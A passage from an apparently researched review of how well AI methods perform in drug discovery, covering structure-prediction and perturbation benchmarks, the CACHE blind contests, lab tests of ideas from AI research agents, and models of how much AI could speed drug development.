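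Co-folding has an advantage over docking. Both *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) and *PoseX* (2025) found that AI methods generally beat conventional software. The most realistic comparison is *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*. Its researchers had determined but not published the structures of 551 molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein, so no model could have trained on them. For the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, Boltz-2 53% and the docking program DOCK3.7 40%.

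The success rate hardly depended on how similar a molecule was to those in the training data, which seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. But up to 326 other structures of the same protein, Mac1, were public before the models' cutoff dates. Much of a drug project consists of improving molecules against a protein that chemists already know well, and co-folding works for that. Even for Mac1, though, it missed changes in the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop swings open.

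Some of the models' other faults were easier to fix. About 16% of the predictions in Runs N' Poses turned part of the molecule into its mirror image, and 23% put atoms impossibly close to the protein. A version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints removed most of these errors, though it was no better on unfamiliar cases. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compared 25 predictions for each case and found that a model is more likely to be right when its predictions agree, so users can treat disagreement as a warning sign.

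### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Many drugs fail in Phase II because their targets were poorly chosen. A model that could predict what happens in a cell when a gene is switched off would help researchers choose better ones. In 2023 *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced such a model and reported that it outperformed the alternatives. Larger models followed, including scGPT and scFoundation, which were trained on measurements of millions of single cells.

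Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models, including these three. They used an experiment in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes, then measured how the rest of the cell's genes responded. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other 62 pairs. The competing method just added the two single effects together:

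predicted level = level with A changed + level with B changed − normal level

If a gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, 7 when A is changed and 6 when B is changed, the prediction for changing both is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. This method uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

The sum of the separate effects of changing each gene is hard to beat because most genes respond roughly as it predicts. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from it in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, about 4%. These exceptions are the interesting cases because addition already predicts the rest. But the models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models predicted much the same result regardless of which pair of genes had been changed.

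The results were similar for genes that had not been changed in the training data. None of the models consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response to all the changes in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. Data from experiments that change genes therefore seem to help more than a large collection of measurements from undisturbed cells.

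The models looked better in their original papers partly because they were compared with weak baselines. One of the baselines for GEARS predicted that changing a gene has no effect, and the linear model in scGPT's test seems to have done the same for any gene absent from its training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to check their code. One team sent a correction that made its own model perform worse. The study's main limitation is that it used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

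Other groups have found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that their simple baseline beat the leading models. They work at Pfizer, which would benefit from a good model. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

Defenders of the large models reply that the ranking depends on how researchers measure error. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several benchmarks with measures on which the large models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The objection is reasonable because an average over a thousand genes can hide a good prediction for the few that matter to a disease. But in July 2026 *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response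 Models* reported that a simple method had again matched or beaten deep-learning models, on four datasets and a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. Developers have at least begun to test their models against stronger competitors. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, for example, compares its model with the linear method of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

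### Predicting how tightly a molecule binds

Boltz-2, which anyone can download, predicts binding strength as well as structure. Its developers reported that it came close in accuracy to free energy perturbation (FEP), the physics-based method behind zasocitinib, and ran about a thousand times faster. According to Niazi, they also reported that it beat every entry in the binding-strength part of CASP16, a blind contest with 140 pairs of proteins and molecules. But Boltz-2 came out in 2025, after the contest, so it was not a blind entry. Walters thinks the evidence does not support the claim that such models are as accurate as FEP.

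The Mac1 researchers tested Boltz-2 on 202 molecules whose binding strength they had measured. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements, compared with about 0.2 for docking. But the predictions were off by an average of 1.6 kilocalories per mole, which is more than a tenfold error in strength, and most overestimated it. Guessing the average strength for every molecule would have given an error of only 0.93. When the researchers used the same measurements to correct for this bias, the error fell to about 0.7. A chemist could therefore use Boltz-2 to decide which molecule to make next, but its absolute numbers are unreliable without measurements to correct them. The study did not compare Boltz-2 with FEP on a large scale, so it can't settle that claim.

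The same group also checked whether the models could tell molecules that bind from molecules that only look as if they should. They used 2,340 molecules that earlier docking projects had selected and laboratories had tested. The table shows how often each method scored a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Protein | Molecules tested | DOCK3.7 | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 |
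|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 76.5% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71% | 46.4% | about 71% |

Boltz-2 did better than a docking program in one test, worse in another and equally well in a third, though the docking program runs about 10,000 times faster. AlphaFold 3's confidence score, which its developers did not design for this purpose, was close to useless. The researchers caution that docking probably had an advantage because it had been used to choose the molecules.

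### Company figures for newer models and antibodies

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its new drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar structures, and better than physics-based methods at predicting binding strength. These would be major advances on the two problems where independent tests have been most disappointing, but Isomorphic did not release the model, so other groups could not test it. Doubling AlphaFold 3's score of 29% on the least familiar cases would still leave about four in ten wrong.

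In 2025 Chai Discovery made a similarly bold claim about antibodies, large proteins that are much harder to design than ordinary drug molecules. The company reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its model Chai-2 bound to their targets, after testing up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. Earlier methods often required researchers to screen thousands or millions of candidates. The company made the antibodies and measured whether they bound, which is stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

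Chai-2 also found at least one binder for half of the targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce a binder for about 97% of targets. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on some targets. A drug company would want to know in advance whether its own target was one of these. In an independent test, someone else would choose the targets and measure the results, and every design would be reported.

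### Blind contests

The best independent tests of whether computers can find new drug molecules are the CACHE challenges, run by the Canadian non-profit Conscience. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers choose a protein, and about 25 teams each pick up to 100 molecules from a commercial catalogue. An independent laboratory buys and tests them. Teams with a promising result then choose up to 50 similar molecules for a second round, which helps expose false alarms. A committee of industry scientists, including Walters, scores the results without knowing which team made each prediction.

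| Contest and protein | Molecules tested | Binders in the first round | Hit rate | Further findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LRRK2, Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 | 3.7% | All the confirmed binders were weak |
| 2: Nsp13, coronaviruses | 1,957 | about 14 | 0.7% | Two families of molecules also blocked the enzyme |
| 3: Mac1, coronaviruses | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% | 27 of the 28 resembled known binders |
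| 4: CBLB, cancer | 1,688 | 2 | 0.1% | One of the two was chemically new |
| 5: MCHR1, obesity | 1,455 | 26 | 1.8% | Nine of 24 teams found convincing binders |
| 6: SETDB1, cancer | 1,344 | 29 | 2.2% | Only one is a high-confidence result so far |

The hit rates are not strictly comparable, because the laboratories used different tests and thresholds. CACHE describes the fourth contest as especially difficult, and the figure for it counts only molecules that clearly passed both rounds. The sixth contest is unfinished, and most of the 29 binders that CACHE lists still need confirmation.

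These rates are well below those in the scientific literature. *Cache*, a paper by a team from the first contest, cites average hit rates of about 7% for published computer screens of very large libraries, which no CACHE contest has reached. One likely reason, which Niazi also raises, is that researchers seldom publish predictions that fail. *Cache* gives hit rates of 0.01–0.14% for ordinary laboratory screening, so the computer methods still seem much better than testing a library at random. But part of that advantage comes from a generous standard, since the first contest counted molecules that bound thousands of times more weakly than a typical drug.

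The third contest used Mac1, the protein on which co-folding placed 70% of molecules correctly. The organisers had asked for new kinds of molecule, and over 85% of those submitted were chemically novel. But 27 of the 28 that bound contained a ring structure already common among known binders. Placing a molecule that is known to bind is evidently much easier than finding a new one. In the first contest, the organisers also asked the teams to pick out the active molecules from the full list of submissions. The teams' choices were not significantly better than chance, according to CACHE.

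AI has not clearly beaten older methods in these contests. In the third, 17 of 23 teams used machine learning, but four of the seven best entries relied on physics alone. *CACHE Challenge #2* reports that the best methods in the second included conventional screening both with and without deep learning. Conscience (2026) announced the results of the fifth in August. Most teams in that contest worked from protein structures predicted by AI, because no experimental structure existed. The most potent molecule came from a team that used quantum chemistry to compare candidates with known binders, although a generative model from Stanford took third place in CACHE's published table. Conscience concludes that "no single breakthrough has yet emerged".

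Computational methods do better at improving a hit than at finding one. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* describes how one team in the first contest used physics-based calculations to choose molecules related to its hits for the second round. Eight of the 35 molecules tested (23%) bound measurably, though still weakly.

The published results mostly concern older software. The fifth contest opened in December 2023, before the release of AlphaFold 3, and the sixth opened in May 2024, a year before Boltz-2. Teams in the seventh, which opened in August 2025, could use both programs. They have submitted predictions for PGK2, an enzyme that sperm need in order to swim, and by August 2026 the organisers were preparing to ship the molecules for testing.

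## Have discoveries by AI research agents been confirmed?

Laboratory experiments have supported several discoveries by AI research agents. Nearly all of these experiments used cells, and the agents' developers or their partners usually ran them. The ideas have tended to be close to published work. None of the treatments has yet helped patients with the disease the agent proposed it for.

### How a research agent works

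Robin, built by the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, covers more of the research process than most agents. As Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin*, a person types in the name of a disease, and Robin writes general questions about it. A literature-search agent answers the questions from published papers. Robin then uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test that could show whether a drug affects that mechanism.

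Robin then ranks the proposals. A language model acts as judge, reading two proposals at a time and picking the better one. A standard formula turns the wins and losses into a strength, s, for each proposal:

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win three comparisons in four. Robin uses the top-ranked test to look for drugs. It reads more papers and proposes 30 existing compounds. A second agent writes a report on each, and Robin ranks the compounds in the same way. Thirty compounds make 435 possible pairs, and the judge evaluates 300 of them.

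People then choose compounds from the list, run the experiment, upload the data and tell Robin what kind of analysis they want. A third agent writes and runs the analysis code. It can reach different answers from the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus. The results feed into a new list of drugs.

The ranking reflects the judge's preferences, which may not predict which ideas work. FutureHouse based the judge's instructions on experts' choices, and on average about seven of the judge's top ten ideas were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair twice, the judge picked the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This consistency is weak evidence of good judgment, since a judge that always preferred the longer proposal would score 100%.

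Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". They are more modest in the paper, where they report that Robin's protocols were not detailed enough to follow in a laboratory and that the data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by specialists. Robin also called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team replaced the free-running agent with a fixed script.

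*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament, and merge or rewrite the winners. People then do all the experiments. The tournament scores rise with more computing time, but the system awards those scores itself. Experts also ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ordering would give 2.5, and a difference that small means very little with 11 problems.

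### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues tested two sets of drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists chose the five drugs in the first set from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions. Three of them (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, and the other two did little or nothing. The researchers repeated each experiment three times and used TK6, a line of non-cancerous blood cells, as the control for binimetinib.

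Whether three out of five is a good result depends on how often any plausible drug would pass, and the paper includes no comparison set of drugs picked at random or by specialists working alone. If a quarter of plausible drugs slow these cells, three or more out of five would succeed by chance about 10% of the time. If half do, the chance is 50%.

Binimetinib was not a new idea either, because doctors had already tested it in patients with this leukaemia. In a Phase II trial published in 2019, it worked poorly on its own in people who had been through many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a real difference. But later in the same paper, the system's analysis recommends binimetinib for frail patients who have had many treatments, and they sound a lot like the people in that trial.

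For the second set, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Specialists picked three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive. Other researchers had already studied its target, IRE1α, in this leukaemia. The table shows the concentration that halved each cell type's growth, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell.

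| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

The researchers emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control, which might leave room for a safe dose. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose high enough to stop those cancers would harm the healthy cells more. The team also tested seven drug combinations in two leukaemia lines. The drugs worked better together than expected in five combinations in one line and three in the other, but only two combinations were common to both.

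### Liver scarring, and an answer the humans already had

Co-Scientist suggested treating liver fibrosis by targeting changes in how cells package their DNA, and experts chose three of its top suggestions. A group at Stanford tested drugs against these three targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown to behave like the organ. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiment only briefly and don't report the sample size or the size of the effect.

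One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine that blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases. Niki and colleagues reported in 1999 that another drug of this type kept rat liver cells from turning into the kind that produces scar tissue. The basic idea was over 25 years old, though the choice of vorinostat and the test in human organoids may have been new.

The third claim is about how DNA spreads between bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that can build a protein shell and travel to other cells, taking genes for antibiotic resistance with them. Nearly identical copies turn up in quite different species, which was hard to explain. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, and each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. Before publishing this, they gave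 Co-Scientist a little background and asked it how the same DNA reaches different species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as theirs.

This is the cleanest of Co-Scientist's three tests, because the answer was unpublished and experiments had already shown that it was right. But it is a single question, written by people who knew the answer. The same group had also published a paper in 2023 whose title reported that these stretches of DNA steal tails from viruses. Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that all the pieces were in print, but in different places. The system put them together without being held back by the researchers' earlier assumption that the tails had to come from a virus in the same cell.

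By February 2025, people had given Co-Scientist at least 203 research goals, and the paper reports laboratory experiments on three problems. The small number is understandable because experiments are expensive, but it leaves the system's overall hit rate unknown.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin's best-known proposal is for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. In the first round, the researchers tested five of its suggestions (four single compounds and one pair), and one, Y-27632, worked. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the best of ten was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma. Both compounds block an enzyme called ROCK.

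The experiments used ARPE-19, a standard line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent particles made from *E. coli* because these were easier to get. The researchers compared treated cells with cells that received only the solvent. They took at least 4,000 measurements per well, but the paper's main text does not give the number of wells per drug.

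According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised uptake to 7.5 times the control level. A human scientist analysed the same data and got 1.75 times. The scientist also subtracted background fluorescence, but the paper describes that background as minimal, so it can't explain a fourfold difference. Both analyses showed an increase, but the paper leads with the larger figure and gives the smaller one only in parentheses. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, which makes the comparison between the two drugs uneven. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test more doses to be sure which is better.

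Earlier researchers had come close to the idea. One paper Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had searched for compounds that increase this swallowing, using the light-sensing fragments that Robin's team replaced. Others had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, but proposing them for the dry form because they increase swallowing was new.

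When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, FutureHouse reported that it had added tests in cells taken directly from human retinal tissue, which are more realistic than ARPE-19. Robin had also proposed KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock and has never been given to people. These results make the effect in cells more believable, but they don't show that getting cells to swallow more debris slows the disease, which is the kind of theory that failed for BEN-2293.

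### Kosmos: four statements in five

Many of the same researchers tested another agent in a different way (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). The agent, also called Kosmos, gets a dataset and a broad goal, then alternates between analysing data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It writes a report in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

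Statements that interpreted the evidence held up least often, at 58% (11 of 19), compared with about 86% of those based on data analysis and 82% of those based on the literature. The sample of 19 is small, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 80%, but a discovery usually consists of this kind of statement. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with the average 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 32% of the time.

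Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries. Three match results that human researchers had already obtained but Kosmos had not read, much like Co-Scientist's success with bacteria. Four are new, including a suggestion from human genetic data that the enzyme SOD2 protects the heart from scarring. These are mainly analyses of existing data, so they still need to be tested in experiments.

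### The cell model that proposed silmitasertib

In October 2025 Google and Yale University announced that Cell2Sentence-Scale had found a possible way to expose tumours to the immune system. It is a language model trained to process lists of active genes as if they were sentences, and it isn't an agent because it doesn't plan research. The researchers had it predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one with some immune activity and one without. They wanted a drug that would make cells display more of the protein fragments by which immune cells recognise cancer, but only in the setting with some immune activity.

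The model picked silmitasertib, a cancer drug already in human trials. The Yale team tested it in human neuroendocrine cells, according to Particle.news' *Google and Yale Release 27B-Parameter Cell AI*. Silmitasertib with a low dose of interferon, an immune messenger, increased the display of fragments by about 50%, as DHInsights' *Google’s new AI model points the way to making hidden tumors visible* (2025) reports. The drug had no effect by itself, and interferon alone had a modest effect. Google's announcement gives no sample size.

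Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* says that nobody had reported this effect of silmitasertib before, though it acknowledges that the drug's target, CK2, was already known to influence the immune system. The prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong, which counts in its favour. But the 50% rise was measured in a dish, and it may or may not be enough for immune cells to attack a tumour.

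No well-known study by an outside group has replicated the leukaemia, ripasudil or silmitasertib results. This is weak evidence against the results, because a small study that confirmed or contradicted one of them could easily go unnoticed.

### What agents found in 2026

The most discussed result of 2026 came from Anthropic, which set its Claude agents to search genetic databases for unusual enzymes. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a survey of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One of the top candidates was a family from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for each enzyme in this family sits beside a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. According to the session logs, Claude noticed the repeats by reading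 the DNA directly. The repeats are highly active during infection of *Staphylococcus*, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*).

Within days the discovery was in dispute. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that his unpublished doctoral research had described the pattern first. If any of that material reached the model, this is a case of data leakage and is little evidence that Claude can make discoveries. If none did, the agents and the Copenhagen researcher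 found the pattern independently, which would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first but make the pattern more credible.

Agents have also begun to design proteins. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026) reports 354 confirmed binders from 1,320 designs, or 27%, and puts the usual rate at 10–15%. The usual rate comes from other projects with other targets, however, and some targets are much easier than others. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, which makes this better evidence than most of the claims here. Claude ran design software that specialists had already built. In November, OpenAI tried the harder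 task of having models design proteins through reasoning and code, and its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for five targets.

Other agents analyse more data than people have time for. In October, nearly 2,000 of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind agents analysed data from about 7.7 million cells to examine what happened in mouse brains when researchers switched off 1,947 genes. They finished in 32 minutes, but their explanations still need laboratory tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*. The open-source agent OpenScientist faced a stricter check. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, report that the agent used blood proteins to build a model of survival, which then made successful predictions for a group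 of people whose data it had not seen.

Only one of the 2026 systems comes close to removing people from the experiment. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how the system proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results. Yeast suits this approach because it grows quickly and a robot can handle it. The goal of automating experiments is older than language models. *The more you automate, the less you see* cites an earlier "Robot Scientist" that identified the functions of yeast genes by itself.

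In her review of the field, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) concludes that laboratories have confirmed several findings, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". Like Shaywitz and Koller, she sees slow feedback as a major obstacle, one that mathematics largely avoids.

### Do agents only recombine published ideas?

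Sceptics can make a good case, from the developers' own papers, that agents find connections in existing research that people have overlooked, and that their supply of good ideas depends on how many of these there are. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin combines insights already in the literature. The compounds it suggested for macular degeneration include rapamycin, resveratrol, simvastatin and vorinostat, which laboratories have tried against many diseases. Co-Scientist proposed a drug for leukaemia that had already been in a leukaemia trial.

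Defenders reply that people also make discoveries by connecting published facts. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action was well understood by 2010. Researchers took another ten years to find that the same action protects hearing. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil changes the blood, and another described related problems in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Neither set cited the other. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. The use of baricitinib for COVID-19, which saved lives, also came from connecting published facts.

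Robin's developers don't claim a great creative leap. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that when people called the ripasudil idea "obvious in retrospect", Andrew White of FutureHouse took it as a sign that they believed it. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition describes a related disagreement about credit. AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments like the microscope, while critics say new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

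Recombination can be valuable, as the defenders say, but that doesn't show that agents are good at it. Anyone can connect two papers, and most such connections aren't useful. An agent is useful if its suggestions work more often than those of the people it assists. To find out, a laboratory could test 50 suggestions from an agent, 50 from specialists and 50 drawn at random from plausible drugs, without knowing which was which. Such a trial would cost much less than a single Phase II study.

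The defenders' argument also doesn't cover discoveries that begin when someone notices something odd. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Claude's viral repeats are the best candidate for a discovery of this kind by an agent, so the dispute with the Copenhagen researcher bears on whether an agent has made one, as well as on who gets credit.

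### A ladder of evidence

The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest and places each claim at the highest level it has reached.

| Level of evidence | Claims that have reached it |
|---|---|
| Plausible to experts | Most of Co-Scientist's other hypotheses; the GPT-Rosalind leads from mouse brains |
| Supported by existing or hidden data | Kosmos's new findings; OpenScientist's survival model; Claude's viral repeats, whose function is unknown |
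| Works in a laboratory test by the developers or their partners | Co-Scientist's leukaemia and liver drugs; ripasudil and KL001; silmitasertib with interferon; GPT-6's proteins; the yeast findings |
| Outsiders measure it, or reach the same result separately | Claude's protein binders; the bacterial gene-transfer mechanism, which people found first |
| Works in animals with the disease | None of these claims |
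| Works in patients | None of these claims |

Some placements are debatable. Laboratories outside Anthropic tested Claude's proteins, but they measured its designs and did not repeat the whole project. If the Copenhagen researcher's account is right and no information leaked, the viral repeats belong one or two levels higher. The last two levels apply only to treatments, so the gene-transfer finding is already at the highest level a discovery in basic biology can reach.

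The treatments still need most of their testing. At Chancellor's rates, even a drug that has passed Phase I has only about a 14% chance of approval, and a result in cultured cells is much weaker evidence than such a drug normally has. Ripasudil is further along because doctors already prescribe it as eye drops. But eye drops usually deliver little of a drug to the retina, so its supporters would first have to show that enough gets there, and then that it preserves sight in a disease that progresses over years.

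## How much faster could AI make drug development?

If AI found new drugs ten times faster and nothing else changed, a drug that now takes 13 years to reach patients would take eight and a half. Testing takes most of those years, and AI has so far done little to shorten it. Better predictions of which drugs will work in patients would probably help more than speed, because most drugs that enter trials fail. The most optimistic forecasters expect AI to improve both prediction and speed, and to fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10.

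### What happens when only one step gets faster

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. His rule, Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose discovery takes 5 years and everything afterwards, from animal tests to approval, takes 8. Then f is 5/13, or about 0.385. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the result is

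speed-up = 1 / (0.615 + 0.0385) ≈ 1.5

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.5 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery instant | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Everything after discovery twice as fast | 9 years | 1.4 |
| Both the first and third changes | 4.5 years | 2.9 |
| Discovery ten times faster, everything after it in one year | 1.5 years | 8.7 |

The durations are round numbers, but realistic. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, an essay on the blog Bearably Light, gives four to five years for work before human trials and six to ten years for the trials. Its example of fast AI design is an Exscientia drug that took about 11 months, which makes s about five rather than ten.

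Amdahl's law also applies within discovery. Kazimi reports that coding agents at Nimbus rewrote and extended a large chemistry program in about a week, a job that might once have taken months. Chemists still have to make and test the molecules, so the whole search speeds up much less than the programming does. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who has worked with AI drug companies, makes a similar point in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). He says these companies usually tackle only a small part of a ten-year process.

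The calculation describes the wait for a single drug. The number of new drugs each year depends on how many enter trials and what share of them pass. A company could use a faster search to produce more candidates, but it would need the money and patients to test them.

### Why better odds in Phase II matter more

At Chancellor's rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials are approved. Faster discovery would make those drugs available sooner. Doubling the Phase II success rate from 28% to 56% would raise the number approved to 13.

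At the prices Sertkaya and colleagues estimated, spending on trials and FDA review would also fall from about $434 million to about $307 million per approved drug, even though twice as many drugs would go through Phase III. The company would need half as many candidates for each success, which would halve its discovery costs per approved drug even if its software were no faster.

Speed still has some value of its own. A patent runs for a fixed time, so a drug that reaches the market a year earlier earns an extra year of protected sales. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) cites an estimate that getting a new therapy to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

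### Eroom's law

Drug makers have acquired much faster tools before, and for decades their productivity fell anyway. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. At that rate, a new drug cost roughly 100 times as much in 2010 as in 1950. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip.

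*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some improvements that should have lowered costs. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. Yet drugs were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

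A popular explanation is that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people seldom say what the fruit is, and tend to judge how hard it is to reach by how much recent drugs cost, which makes the argument circular. A second explanation is that new drugs have to compete with effective older ones, many of them now cheap. This competition makes a new drug less valuable, but it doesn't make one harder to find.

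In 2020 Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the decline described by Eroom's law had stopped around 2010, before the current enthusiasm for AI. The law is therefore a poor basis for predicting the next 20 years, though the earlier decline suggests that faster tools alone may not make drug development more productive.

### A better test against a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley proposed that the missing factor was predictive validity, and they built a mathematical model to show how much it matters. Each candidate in the model has a score on a laboratory test, Y, and a score for how well it would do in patients, R. Both scores follow bell curves. The correlation between them measures the test's predictive validity, with 1 for a test that ranks the candidates perfectly and 0 for a useless one. Researchers keep only the candidates that score above a cutoff, y, and a drug works if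 it reaches a standard, r, in patients. The share of kept candidates that work is then

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The table applies this formula to a search in which 1% of all candidates would work.

| Correlation between test and patients | Share that work, keeping the top 1 in 1,000 | Share that work, keeping the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
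| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

Suppose a team starts with a correlation of 0.2 and keeps the top 1 in 1,000 molecules. If it tests ten times as many molecules for each one it keeps, the share of kept molecules that work rises from 5% to 6%. If it raises the correlation to 0.3 instead, the share rises to 8%. Raising the correlation by 0.1 also helps more than testing ten times as many molecules when the correlation starts at 0.3 or 0.4. Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 can outweigh a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, increase in the number of molecules tested. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider such a gain small, or too small to measure.

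In the model, adding a second test can make decisions worse if its results mostly match the first test's but have little to do with patients. An AI model trained to reproduce the results of a cell test could have this problem. It might predict those results quickly and accurately but add nothing to what the cell test shows about patients.

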